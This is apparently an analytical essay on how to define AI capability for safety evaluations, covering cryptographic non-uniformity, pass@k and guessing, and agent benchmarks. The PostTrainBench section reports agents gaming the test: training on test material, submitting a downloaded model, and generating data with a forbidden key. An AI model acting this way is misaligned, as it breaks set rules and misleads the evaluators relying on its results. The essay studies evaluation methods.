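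Mihir Bellare, Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway used a definition with this weakness in 1994. Their 2000 journal version, *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code*, added the program's length to its running time. The total for the table of keys is then at least 2^128, which is no better than trying every key.

*Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) showed that counting a program's length isn't enough. A talk by Bernstein and Lange with the same title starts with the weakness of counting only steps, using a program that prints any of the first eight digits of pi in four steps. The program stores the eight digits inside nested "if" statements and does no arithmetic, and the step count leaves out the branches it skips. A program of this type can print any of the first 2^k digits in k + 1 steps. Counting length deals with such programs because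 they have to store every answer, but some programs store far less.

### Attacks that cost more to find than to run

P-256 is a standard that web browsers and servers use to agree on secret keys. The best published attack takes about 2^128 operations. Bernstein and Lange showed that there is an attack program that takes about 2^85, including the program's length, and nearly always succeeds. The program contains a table of about 2^85 partial results that help against any key under the standard. Their method for producing the program takes about 2^170 operations.

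The attack on AES-128 takes roughly 2^86 operations to run and 2^128 to find. Bernstein and Lange also describe attacks that take fewer than 2^128 operations against two other standard systems, RSA-3072 and DSA-3072. The evidence that these attacks exist depends on standard assumptions about how the systems behave, and computer experiments strongly support those assumptions.

None of this puts users at risk. Bernstein and Lange conjecture that nobody will ever print the P-256 attack, and they object only to the definition. The 2000 rule counts each unit of a table as one unit, however long it took to compute, so it leaves out the roughly 2^85 operations needed to compute each entry in the P-256 table.

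Bernstein and Lange argue that ignoring the computation needed to find an attack can leave users less secure. Ignoring it can only make attackers look stronger than they are, but it exaggerates their strength more for some systems than for others. Suppose the best attack on one system takes 2^60 operations to run but 2^300 to find, while the best attack on another takes 2^70 to run and is already known. A user who compares only the operations needed to run each attack will choose the second system, even though attackers can break it and have no practical way to find the attack on the first.

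DSA, a standard for digital signatures, is a more realistic case. Its security depends on the sizes of two numbers, and making either one bigger slows it down. Suppose the slowest version a user can tolerate has 3,072 bits for one number and 256 for the other. If finding attacks took no computation, the best choice at the same speed would be about 2,705 and 330 bits. But it does take computation, so a user who switches to those sizes loses several bits of real security, and each bit lost halves the computation needed for a real attack.

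The same thing can happen with safeguards for AI models. A company with a limited safety budget might spend it guarding against a very fast program that no one could find, and have too little left to guard against a slower one that its model could write in an afternoon.

### Four repairs

Bernstein and Lange analysed four ways to change the definition:

| Change | Effect on the attacks that are hard to find | Do they recommend it? |
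|---|---|---|
| Count the logic gates in a circuit that carries out the attack | Small, because the attacks look up table entries in large batches, which gates can do fairly cheaply | No |
| Multiply the area of the chip by the time it takes | Removes the advantage of nearly all of them | Yes |
| Count only attacks that a small program can print at limited cost | Excludes all of them | Yes |
| Require one attack to work against a whole family of systems | Excludes them if the family is varied enough | No |

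Multiplying area by time makes storage count heavily. Most of the area of a chip that holds a giant table sits idle, and for about the same money its owner could fill that area with circuits that do useful work. By this measure, the best known attack on P-256 again takes about 2^128, even when preparation isn't counted. Preparation still helps some cipher attacks that have a very low chance of success.

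A limit on what M builds should count hardware in the same way. A program that runs for one hour on 10,000 chips uses 10,000 chip-hours, but a definition that limits only the running time would treat it like a program that runs for one hour on a single chip.

The other change they recommend deals directly with the cost of finding. Bernstein and Lange call it constructivity. They define the insecurity of a system as

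max Pr[A succeeds],

over all programs B that print an attack A, where B has a limit on its size and its cost, and A has a limit on its cost. Without the size limit, B could simply contain A and print it. Without the cost limit on B, a tiny program could spend 2^170 operations computing the P-256 table. The probability has to include B's luck as well as A's. Otherwise the best B would be a program that prints random text, since it has some chance of printing the perfect attack.

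Bernstein and Lange support the assumption that attacks come from small programs by pointing out that people find attacks, and that people are rather small computers by the standards of codebreaking. They also give the counterargument that many people working together have written gigabytes of software. People could also build a machine that finds attacks they would never have found themselves. To cover this case, Bernstein and Lange consider chains in which each program prints a larger one, with a cost limit on every program in the chain. If M trains a second model that writes the attack, the building cost has to include the work of both models.

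This repair doesn't work well for short answers. A SHA-512 collision is only about 1,000 bits long, so even a small B could contain one. Bernstein and Lange think their definition is meaningful for hash codes of about a megabyte, and leave SHA-512 as an open problem. The input that crashes the web server is only 215 bytes, so some small B contains it too.

M is a particular existing model, so an evaluator can give it the task and record its output and the resources it uses, without considering every possible B. If M has memorised the 215 bytes, it will print them at once, and it should count as capable because the danger is real. Otherwise, it will have to use resources to search for them.

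Bernstein and Lange reject the fourth change because people use AES, P-256 and RSA-3072 specifically, and a statement about a large family of variants doesn't establish how secure any one of them is. Evaluators could similarly require M's program to break into many servers that they choose after M has finished. That would be a good test of general skill, and a program that prints one stored answer would fail it. But if half the hospitals in a country use the same server, one stored answer is enough to break into all of them.

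Bernstein and Lange also doubt that Rogaway's approach avoids the problem, because he doesn't define what it means for a proof to give a program "explicitly". A proof could go through every pair of texts and, for each one, give a program that prints that pair if it collides. Some pair must collide, so the proof contains a working collision-finder, although its author has no idea which program it is. Limiting the proof's length doesn't help, since a short proof containing only the right pair also exists. They conclude that any workable version of the approach has to measure how much computing it takes to produce the program.

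### The case for ignoring the cost of finding

Many theorists defend the older definitions. The dispute became heated in 2012 over HMAC, a common method for checking that nobody has altered a message. In 2006 Bellare had published a proof that HMAC is secure if part of its hash function is secure. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, explain that the proof used a pair of messages chosen to maximise a certain probability, which nobody has a practical way to find. The proof therefore has to assume that this part of the hash function resists even attacks using messages that no one can practically find, but Bellare had considered only ordinary attacks.

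Counting the work of finding the program greatly weakened the guarantee. For a close relative of HMAC and messages of up to about a million blocks, Bellare estimated that the proof guaranteed security for up to 2^44 requests with the hash function MD5 and 2^60 with SHA-1. Koblitz and Menezes calculated that it guarantees security for at most 2^22 and 2^30 requests, or about four million and one billion.

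Bellare replied that definitions of this kind had always allowed such attacks, and that he had assumed readers knew this. In *The HMAC brawl*, Bernstein (2012) quotes the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell, who insisted that the proof contained no flaw. Lindell was right about the theorem, but the estimate of what it guarantees in practice was wrong.

Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser give a more general defence in their lecture notes. They argue that it is better to prove a system secure against stronger attackers, and an attacker who gets free preparation is stronger. Koblitz and Menezes reply that this also strengthens the theorem's assumption. The theorem has the form "if the hash function resists these attackers, the system does too", and codebreakers have tested hash functions only against attacks that someone can find. Neither version implies the other.

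This reply seems correct, and it also applies to safety cases. "No program can break into this server within an hour" would be a strong premise if it were true. But all the evidence comes from people and models that tried to find such a program, so it supports only a claim about what they can find.

*Another look at non-uniformity* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2013) called the older approach "unnatural and undesirable" for practical purposes. Many theorists still prefer it, partly because it is cautious. *Random Oracles and Non-Uniformity* (Coretti, Dodis and colleagues, 2017) studies a compromise in which the attacker may store S bits of information before the attack and make T requests during it. This separates preparation from use, but it limits only how much the attacker stores, not how much work went into computing it. Leaving that work unlimited is sensible for a designer who fears an opponent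 with years to prepare and a budget nobody can estimate.

### Adding up building and running costs

A definition of capability should count both the building cost b, which someone pays once, and the running cost r, which someone pays for every use. For n uses,

total cost = b + n·r
average cost = b/n + r.

Suppose M spends $24,000 of computing on a program that breaks into a certain make of server, including all the versions that failed, and each run then costs $10. These figures are invented:

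| Servers attacked | Total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24,010 | $24,010 |
| 100 | $25,000 | $250 |
| 10,000 | $124,000 | $12.40 |

If M could also break into each server for $250 without building anything first, the program would pay for itself at the hundredth server. The average cost per server is the right figure for predicting whether a criminal would bother. Someone who earns $100 per server is still at a loss after 266 servers and makes an overall profit from the 267th on.

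But the builder has to pay the $24,000 before the first break-in. The total matters, and the average of $12.40 is irrelevant, if the attacker has only $5,000. The same is true if a single success does the harm, as it would for someone who wants to shut down one particular hospital.

Bernstein and Lange make this point about P-256. If an attacker used the program against 2^40 keys, the runs would take 2^125 operations in total, far fewer than the 2^170 needed to find the program. Dividing the 2^170 among the keys gives 2^130 per key, which is worse than the ordinary attack. With 2^80 keys, the average would drop to about 2^90 and look excellent, but nobody would ever finish finding the program and reach the first key. They estimate that a 65-megawatt data centre could do 2^87 of the simplest operations in a year, so 2^170 would take it at least 10^25 years.

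Spreading the preparation over many uses is sometimes realistic. MIT's course handout *Non Uniform Computation* notes that attackers have already used preparation to break key exchange when many servers shared the same prime. In the Logjam attack, published in 2015, David Adrian and colleagues spent a week on preparation for one 512-bit prime and could then break individual connections in about a minute each. Averaged over 10,000 connections, the preparation adds only about a minute to each. An attacker can feasibly do a week of computing, but not 2^170 operations.

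Every definition should therefore limit b + r, the total resources used up to the first success. If the concern is large-scale harm, the definition can also specify a number of uses, n, and limit b + n·r. Tasks with deadlines still need a separate time limit for each run, because a player who spends a year building a chess engine still has to move before the clock runs out.

### When the counting starts

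The evaluator has to decide which earlier uses of resources to include. Training M may have taken far more resources than anything M will build, but that training is finished and doesn't have to be repeated when someone gives M a new task. To assess what M can do now, the evaluator should start counting when M receives the task.

This creates a loophole if M keeps files from earlier work. Suppose M spent $24,000 on the break-in program last month and saved it. The same task now costs $10, so a test that starts with M's old files will produce a different result from one that starts without them. If the program leaks onto the internet, the task also becomes cheap for anyone who downloads it, including a much weaker model. An evaluator should then record the program as outside help, but a safety case that relied on the high cost of building it is out of date.

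The search for a good prompt should also count toward the resources used to build the program. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that a suitable prompt exists for everything computable, but this is only an existence claim, like the one about the program that prints a collision. A prompt that contains the 215 bytes also exists. Harding and Sharadin require success under "some" background conditions, and the natural way to fix this requirement is to count only conditions that someone can find within the budget. If a team spends a month and a million trial prompts getting M to succeed, both count toward that budget.

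Under these rules the student can no longer take credit for the one-line program. It runs in a fraction of a second, but the 10^500 years of searching count as part of building it. A very lucky student might guess the right 215 bytes on the first try, though, and so build the program with almost no resources. To exclude such luck, the definition also has to specify how many tries are allowed and how often they must succeed.

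## Limiting attempts and requiring a success rate

A student who types 215 random bytes has about a 1 in 10^518 chance of crashing the web server, and a million attempts would hardly improve the odds. Nobody would call this an ability, but it must count as one under a definition that doesn't limit attempts.

The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

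pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Unless p is zero, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. It reaches one half after about 0.7/p attempts, which is 70 if p is 1% and 700,000 if p is one in a million. With no limit on k, pass@k only shows whether p is zero.

On some tests, this matters even when k is only about 1,000. Every answer on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who picks a number at random without reading the question has p = 1/1,000. With 1,024 attempts per question, this guesser gets about 64% of the questions right at least once, and with 5,000 attempts, more than 99%. A guesser who never repeats an answer needs at most 1,000 attempts to get any question right.

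### The dispute over base and trained models

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably, and pass@k was central to the dispute. Many models that reason at length are trained with this method. The model attempts many problems, a checker marks the final answers, and the training program adjusts the model to make outputs with right answers more likely. Researchers call the model before this training the base model.

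Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models at large k, since a model may need many attempts to solve a hard problem that is within its reach. For each problem they drew n samples, counted the c correct ones, and estimated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one right answer. With one right answer among ten samples, for example, half of all groups of five contain it.

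The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, on six tests ranging from school word problems to the 2024 AIME. Other experiments tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. The maximum number of attempts per problem, k, was usually 128, 256 or 1,024. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

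Longer training widened the difference. These are the scores of the 7-billion model on competition problems that it had not seen in training:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, the base version of this model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a trained version solved only 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but taught it to solve no new ones and left it unable to solve some it had solved before. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, raised the score well above the base model's when the models were allowed many attempts.

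The decline at large k is small, though, and doesn't occur with every version of the training method. Yue and colleagues compared six versions, and models trained with three of them had a pass@256 of 69.2% to 69.7% on the unseen problems, slightly higher than the base model's.

### How much of a large-k score is guessing

A blind guesser with 1,024 attempts per problem would also solve about 19 of the 30 AIME problems on average. This doesn't show that the models were guessing, and Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Of the remaining problems, the base model got seven right in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and they read its solutions to those. One problem was too unclear to judge, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. They also found the same pattern in programming,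 where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. Of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless treats large-k scores as misleading when there are few possible answers. In one set of probability problems used in the paper, the right answers took only 30 different values, and the base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a proportion τ of its attempts.

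They illustrate the difference with two imaginary models. Model A solves every problem in half its attempts, while model B always solves half the problems and never the rest. Both score 50% with one attempt. With ten attempts, A's pass@k rises to 99.9% while B's stays at 50%. B scores higher on Cover@τ at τ = 0.8, because A solves no problem at least 80% of the time.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ:

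pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

As k grows, the weight shifts towards values of τ near zero. At k = 1,024, 99% of it falls on values below 0.45%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether a model ever solves a problem rather than how often.

Dragoi and colleagues then tested a Qwen2.5 model and several trained versions on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. The original model solved 14.9% of them in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four fifths. The best of the trained versions solved 33.6% and 23.3% at the same thresholds. But on a separate set of integration problems, one of the five training methods produced a model that did worse than the original at both thresholds.

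Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a trained version. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the trained model scored higher at every number of attempts, k, up to 1,024. The 2025 exam was released after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised it. The two models differed little on two easier tests and not at all on Minerva.

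A smaller language model judged the reasoning, because there were too many solutions for people to read. The original problem remains in a weaker form, since if the judge occasionally accepts flawed reasoning, it has many chances to do so in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore had the judge assess each solution several times, and the trained model also scored well when a solution counted only if every verdict was favourable.

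Multiple-choice tests show the effect of guessing most clearly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports scores for the base model Qwen3-14B on the 2024 AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. A blind guesser's scores follow from the formula:

| Attempts | AIME, model | AIME, blind guessing | GPQA-Diamond, model | GPQA-Diamond, blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
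| 1 | 16% | 0.1% | 37% | 25% |
| 4 | 32% | 0.4% | 69% | 68% |
| 16 | 51% | 1.6% | 91% | 99% |
| 256 | 76% | 23% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 90% | 64% | 100% | 100% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the model matches the blind guesser at four attempts and scores lower at 16, presumably because it keeps choosing the same wrong option while the guesser spreads its choices evenly. Training that makes a model more consistent can therefore lower its large-k score on a multiple-choice test even if the model has lost no knowledge. *INFUSER* (2026) excludes pure multiple-choice tests from its pass@k comparisons for this reason. Blind guessing explains very little of the AIME scores up to 16 attempts, but a model that has narrowed the answer to a few candidates can guess far better than blindly.

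Later experiments count against the strongest version of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts for the first time, while others stopped being solvable. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems the model already often solved could lower it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, but a teacher provided guidance on the hardest problems, so some of the gain may have come from the teacher.

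There is still a good argument for using a large k. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) points out that this kind of training can only reinforce right answers that the model sometimes produces, so pass@k shows what further training could make reliable. Under a constructive definition, M may be able to do that training itself. If M succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and has a checker, it can collect its successes and train a second model on them. The rare success then matters a great deal, provided that the resources counted for building the second model include all the failed attempts and the training.

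### Producing a right answer and picking it out

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if a right answer appears anywhere among the k attempts, even if the model can't identify it. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a small base model made 16 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. The right answer appeared at least once for 11 problems but was the most frequent answer for only 5.

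This gap disappears if M has a reliable checker it can use without limit. M can run its candidate inputs against a private copy of the web server and stop at the first crash, so pass@k is its actual chance of success. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that repeated attempts help most on problems that the model can solve but usually doesn't. If the first answer is right, more attempts add little.

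If checking costs money, the budget limits the number of attempts, k. Suppose each attempt costs a, each check costs c, and an attempt succeeds with probability p. The first success then takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost is (a + c)/p. If p is 1% and each attempt costs 10 cents, the average cost is $10 when checking is free. It rises to $500,010 when each check is a laboratory experiment that costs $5,000.

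A checker that makes mistakes limits what more attempts can achieve. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)·f).

If p is 0.1% and f is 1%, an accepted answer has only about a 9% chance of being right. More attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts something, but not the chance that the accepted answer is right.

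Without a checker, M has to choose among its own answers. If it chooses at random, the success rate is still p, however large k is. Choosing the most frequent answer works better if M is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If M gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10%, the most frequent answer is almost certain to be right after enough attempts. But if M gives the right answer 10% of the time and one wrong answer 30%, the most frequent answer is almost certain to be wrong after enough attempts.

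So far, a failed attempt has cost only time or money. An attacker who tries inputs on the hospital's live server may also get caught. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, leads to discovery with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance of succeeding before discovery is then

p / (p + q),

even with no limit on attempts. With p = 1% and q = 4%, it is 20%. An attacker with a private copy of the server can avoid most of this risk by practising on the copy first. A definition should therefore set one limit for attempts in private and another for attempts on the real target.

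Failed attempts can also do damage. If an attempt to take control of the hospital's server succeeds 1% of the time, there will be 99 failures on average before the first success, and some of them may shut the server down. A claim that M can't take control of the server doesn't cover those shutdowns, so a safety case has to treat "shut down the server" as a separate task with its own success rate.

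### Sampling thousands of programs per puzzle

A well-known 2024 experiment on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, combined many attempts with an imperfect checker that took little compute. Each puzzle gives a few examples, usually three, in which an unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle. He picked the 12 most promising, showed the model what they produced on the examples, and had it write about 3,000 corrected versions. He then chose answers for the new grid by a vote among the programs that reproduced every example. A program can fit three examples and still have the wrong rule, but the test allowed three submissions per puzzle. The method solved 50% of a random sample of 100 puzzles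 from the public test set.

Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without the corrections would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with his best prompt and 1.5 million with his first one. Better prompts and feedback replaced a very large number of extra attempts, so a limit on attempts means little unless the claim also states how the evaluator set up the model.

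Greenblatt adds that choosing among 6,000 random Python programs would not have worked at all, which shows that GPT-4o contributed a lot by putting a correct program among a few thousand candidates. The score alone doesn't show this, because brute-force search without any AI can solve at least half of ARC-AGI, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. ARC Prize estimated that beating the whole test by search would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

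The original puzzles are now easy for leading models. In ARC Prize's results up to 20 November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5% on them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on a harder second version and 100% on a third, a set of interactive environments with no stated rules or goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the benchmark's annual competition, where the winning programs can run offline, the best score on the second version rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

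### Choosing the number of attempts and the success rate

A capability claim needs both a number of attempts and a success rate. The success rate is the share of complete tries that accomplish the task, and one complete try can contain many attempts. In Greenblatt's experiment, a complete try at one puzzle included about 8,000 programs and up to three submissions.

A capability claim needs both a limit on attempts and a required success rate. Suppose a model must succeed in half of all complete tries, where each try allows k attempts and a reliable checker identifies any success. If k is 1, the model needs a 50% chance of success per attempt (p). With 100 attempts it needs only 0.7%, and with 10,000 only 0.007%. Even a demanding success rate therefore excludes almost no models if the evaluator can make k as large as they like.

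Researchers who use pass@k to compare training methods tend to keep k small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, because a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer and makes models harder to tell apart. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) stops at 8, partly to save compute. These limits are sensible for research, but an attacker has no reason to keep to them.

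For a safety claim, k should be the number of attempts the attacker could make. Someone with $10,000 who pays $2 to make and check each attempt can afford 5,000. If the attacker has no copy of the target server and the server's owner blocks anyone who fails 20 times, k is 20. With a copy, the attacker can divide the 5,000 attempts between the copy and the real server, with at most 20 on the real server.

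The required success rate should depend on how bad one success would be and how many people might try. A company that wants M to do its accounts may need 99%. For an attack on a hospital, even 2% may be too high, because if 50 people each make one complete attempt with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

Evaluators also have to make enough attempts to support the claim. If M fails 1,000 times in a row, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.3%. But at p = 0.3%, an attacker with 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. To show with the same confidence that such an attacker has less than a 10% chance of success, evaluators need roughly 280,000 consecutive failures, or about 30 sets of 10,000 attempts. Few evaluators can make that many attempts for every task, and those who can't should make a weaker claim.

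Before relying on any of these numbers, the evaluator should repeat the replacement test with a random generator in place of M, keeping the same k and the same checker. The generator should produce answers of the right form, because random characters would fail almost any test and their failure would show very little. It should pick one of the four options for GPQA-Diamond, a whole number from 0 to 999 for the AIME, and a program from a brute-force search for ARC.

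If the generator reaches the required success rate, M's success is not evidence of ability. In a test of skill, the evaluator can lower k, require correct reasoning or use questions with more possible answers, but in a safety evaluation k has to match the number of attempts an attacker could make. If random guessing breaks into the server within that limit, a developer can't rely on the claim that its model is unable to do so.

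## Limits used in existing tests and safety policies

Research groups that test how well AI agents build programs and models usually set exact limits on time and hardware. Most are much looser about how much computation the agent may use for its own reasoning and how much human knowledge the harness may contain.

### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can train other models. An agent starts with a small base model, which can continue a text but hasn't learned to follow instructions, and has to raise the model's score on one test. It gets ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip that rents for about $2.50 to $3 an hour. The agent may search the web and choose its own data and training method, but it can't train on the test questions, change the scoring software or submit a different model.

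The benchmark pairs four base models with seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, function calling (writing correct requests to other software), creative writing and health advice. Each test's weight in the overall score is proportional to

1 / (s_instruct − s_base),

where s_base is the base models' average score and s_instruct is the average for the versions their developers trained to follow instructions. These averages are 1.7% and 29.2% on the AIME, and 1.5% and 85.0% on function calling, so one point on the AIME counts about three times as much.

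Overall, the base models score 7.5% and the developers' versions score 51.1%. The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that by November, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 32.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2%.

Measuring the agents against the 7.5% baseline makes them look better than they are, because base models often lose points by answering in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues removed the chat format and added a few worked examples to the prompt, the base models scored 18.1% without any training, more than most of the agents achieved in March. On the four-option science questions, almost all the agents' models did worse than random guessing.

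The ten-hour limit often made no difference, because many agents stopped after two or three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the limit. Rank and colleagues tried 20-hour runs but gave up on them because agents often quit before ten hours had passed. A low score from an agent that quits early is weak evidence about what ten hours of work could achieve.

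The benchmark doesn't cap the cost of running the agent's own model. That cost ranged from under $35 to about $910 per run, and the most expensive agent, Qwen3 Max, scored no better than the untrained base models.

*PostTrainBench* also does not limit the knowledge that people put into the harness. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, the rules exclude starter code, a predefined strategy and human interaction. TrainExplorer kept to the ten hours and the single chip, but gave its agents a library of over 300 research papers on training, which its developers had selected and organised. One agent picks promising methods from the library, others propose and run experiments that change one part of the training at a time, and another works out what each change did. With this harness, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

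The developers then removed the help piece by piece, using one of the four base models. The full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning stage and its library, and 34.2% when it could change several parts at once. An older model, GLM-4.7, had scored 7.5% in a plain open-source harness, the same as the untrained base models. It reached 33.4% with ANDES, a harness that includes a tool for generating training data. Whether GLM-4.7 can train models therefore depends on the harness, which the test's time and hardware limits don't cover.

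Some agents used help that the rules forbade. Rank and colleagues had another language model look for cheating, and gave flagged runs the base model's score. The checking model flagged 12 of 84 runs by Opus 4.6, the best performer, for training on test material. After its own training attempts failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted a finished model it had downloaded. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with an OpenAI access key, but did so about four and a half hours later.

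These rules make sense in a test of training skill, but a safety evaluation should usually allow downloaded models, because attackers can use them.

### Counting resources instead of capping them

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how little computing a model needs to match an expert. Its eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each run ends when it has used one H100 for 40 hours or lasted 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

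They recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model's compute multiplier is

GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed

to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

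The limit doesn't count the text that the model generates. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. Its multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4, though this could be due to chance, and its total cost rose by 53%.

A limit in dollars would change the comparison far more. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary. For the price of one expert attempt, the model could make 32 and submit the best.

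The choice of measure also affects how fast models seem to improve. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much of the 40 hours they used, have doubled only about every 15 months, without accelerating.

Feedback also counts as help. Normally the model learns how each submission scored on a set of practice data. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld these scores and the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, but the result suggests a model that does well with a clear score to aim at may do much worse on problems without one. Splitting the work between two agents seems to matter less. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it directed the coding agent and 0.80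 when it did everything itself.

### Human hours and model hours

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, compared AI agents with human experts at several time limits. It has seven research engineering tasks, such as making a piece of GPU code run faster. Each task comes with a working but poor solution, which scores 0, and a good reference solution scores 1. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored about twice as high with 32.

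METR let agents divide their time into many short runs and kept the best result, so the time limit also limited the number of attempts. Those agents used models from 2024. Opus 5.5's result on TasteVal suggests that experts now need much more time to overtake the best agents, though the two benchmarks use different tasks.

METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, uses human time differently, as a measure of task length. The length of each software task is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed the tasks and the testing software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error.

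In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes at a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes at an 80% success rate.

A horizon of 14 hours describes how hard the tasks are for people. It doesn't mean that the model worked for 14 hours, and it gives little information about the resources the model used. According to a review of METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the people had to stop after eight hours, whereas the models had no time limit and a generous token limit.

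OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model for a given set of data. The recommended set-up gives the agent 24 hours on a computer with one Nvidia A10, a much weaker chip than the H100. The agent's score is the share of competitions in which it would have won at least a bronze medal against the original human entrants. The rules require its predictions to come from a model it has built rather than from its own guesses, so MLE-bench excludes direct capability.

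The best agent in the original study, based on OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. If it had had a 16.9% chance in every competition, eight attempts would have raised the figure to 77%. The rise was much smaller because the agent did well in some competitions and had almost no chance in others, a difference that can't be seen in an average success rate. Increasing the time limit from 24 hours to 100 raised the medal rate of an agent based on GPT-4o only from 8.7% to 11.8%. Rank and colleagues cite later work that reached 47% with better harnesses.

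| Test | Time for the agent | Hardware | Main help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | 10 hours | One H100 | Web, public data | Cost of the agent's own model, knowledge in the harness |
| TasteVal | 120 hours, at most 40 of them using the chip | One H100 | Web, coding agent, practice scores | Cost of the model's own thinking |
| RE-Bench | Usually 8 hours | Varies by task | Starting solution, scores | Money |
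| Time horizons | No limit | Varies by task | Tools for running code | Time and money |
| MLE-bench | 24 hours recommended | One A10 recommended | Competition data | Money, knowledge in the harness |

### Two builds and what people contributed

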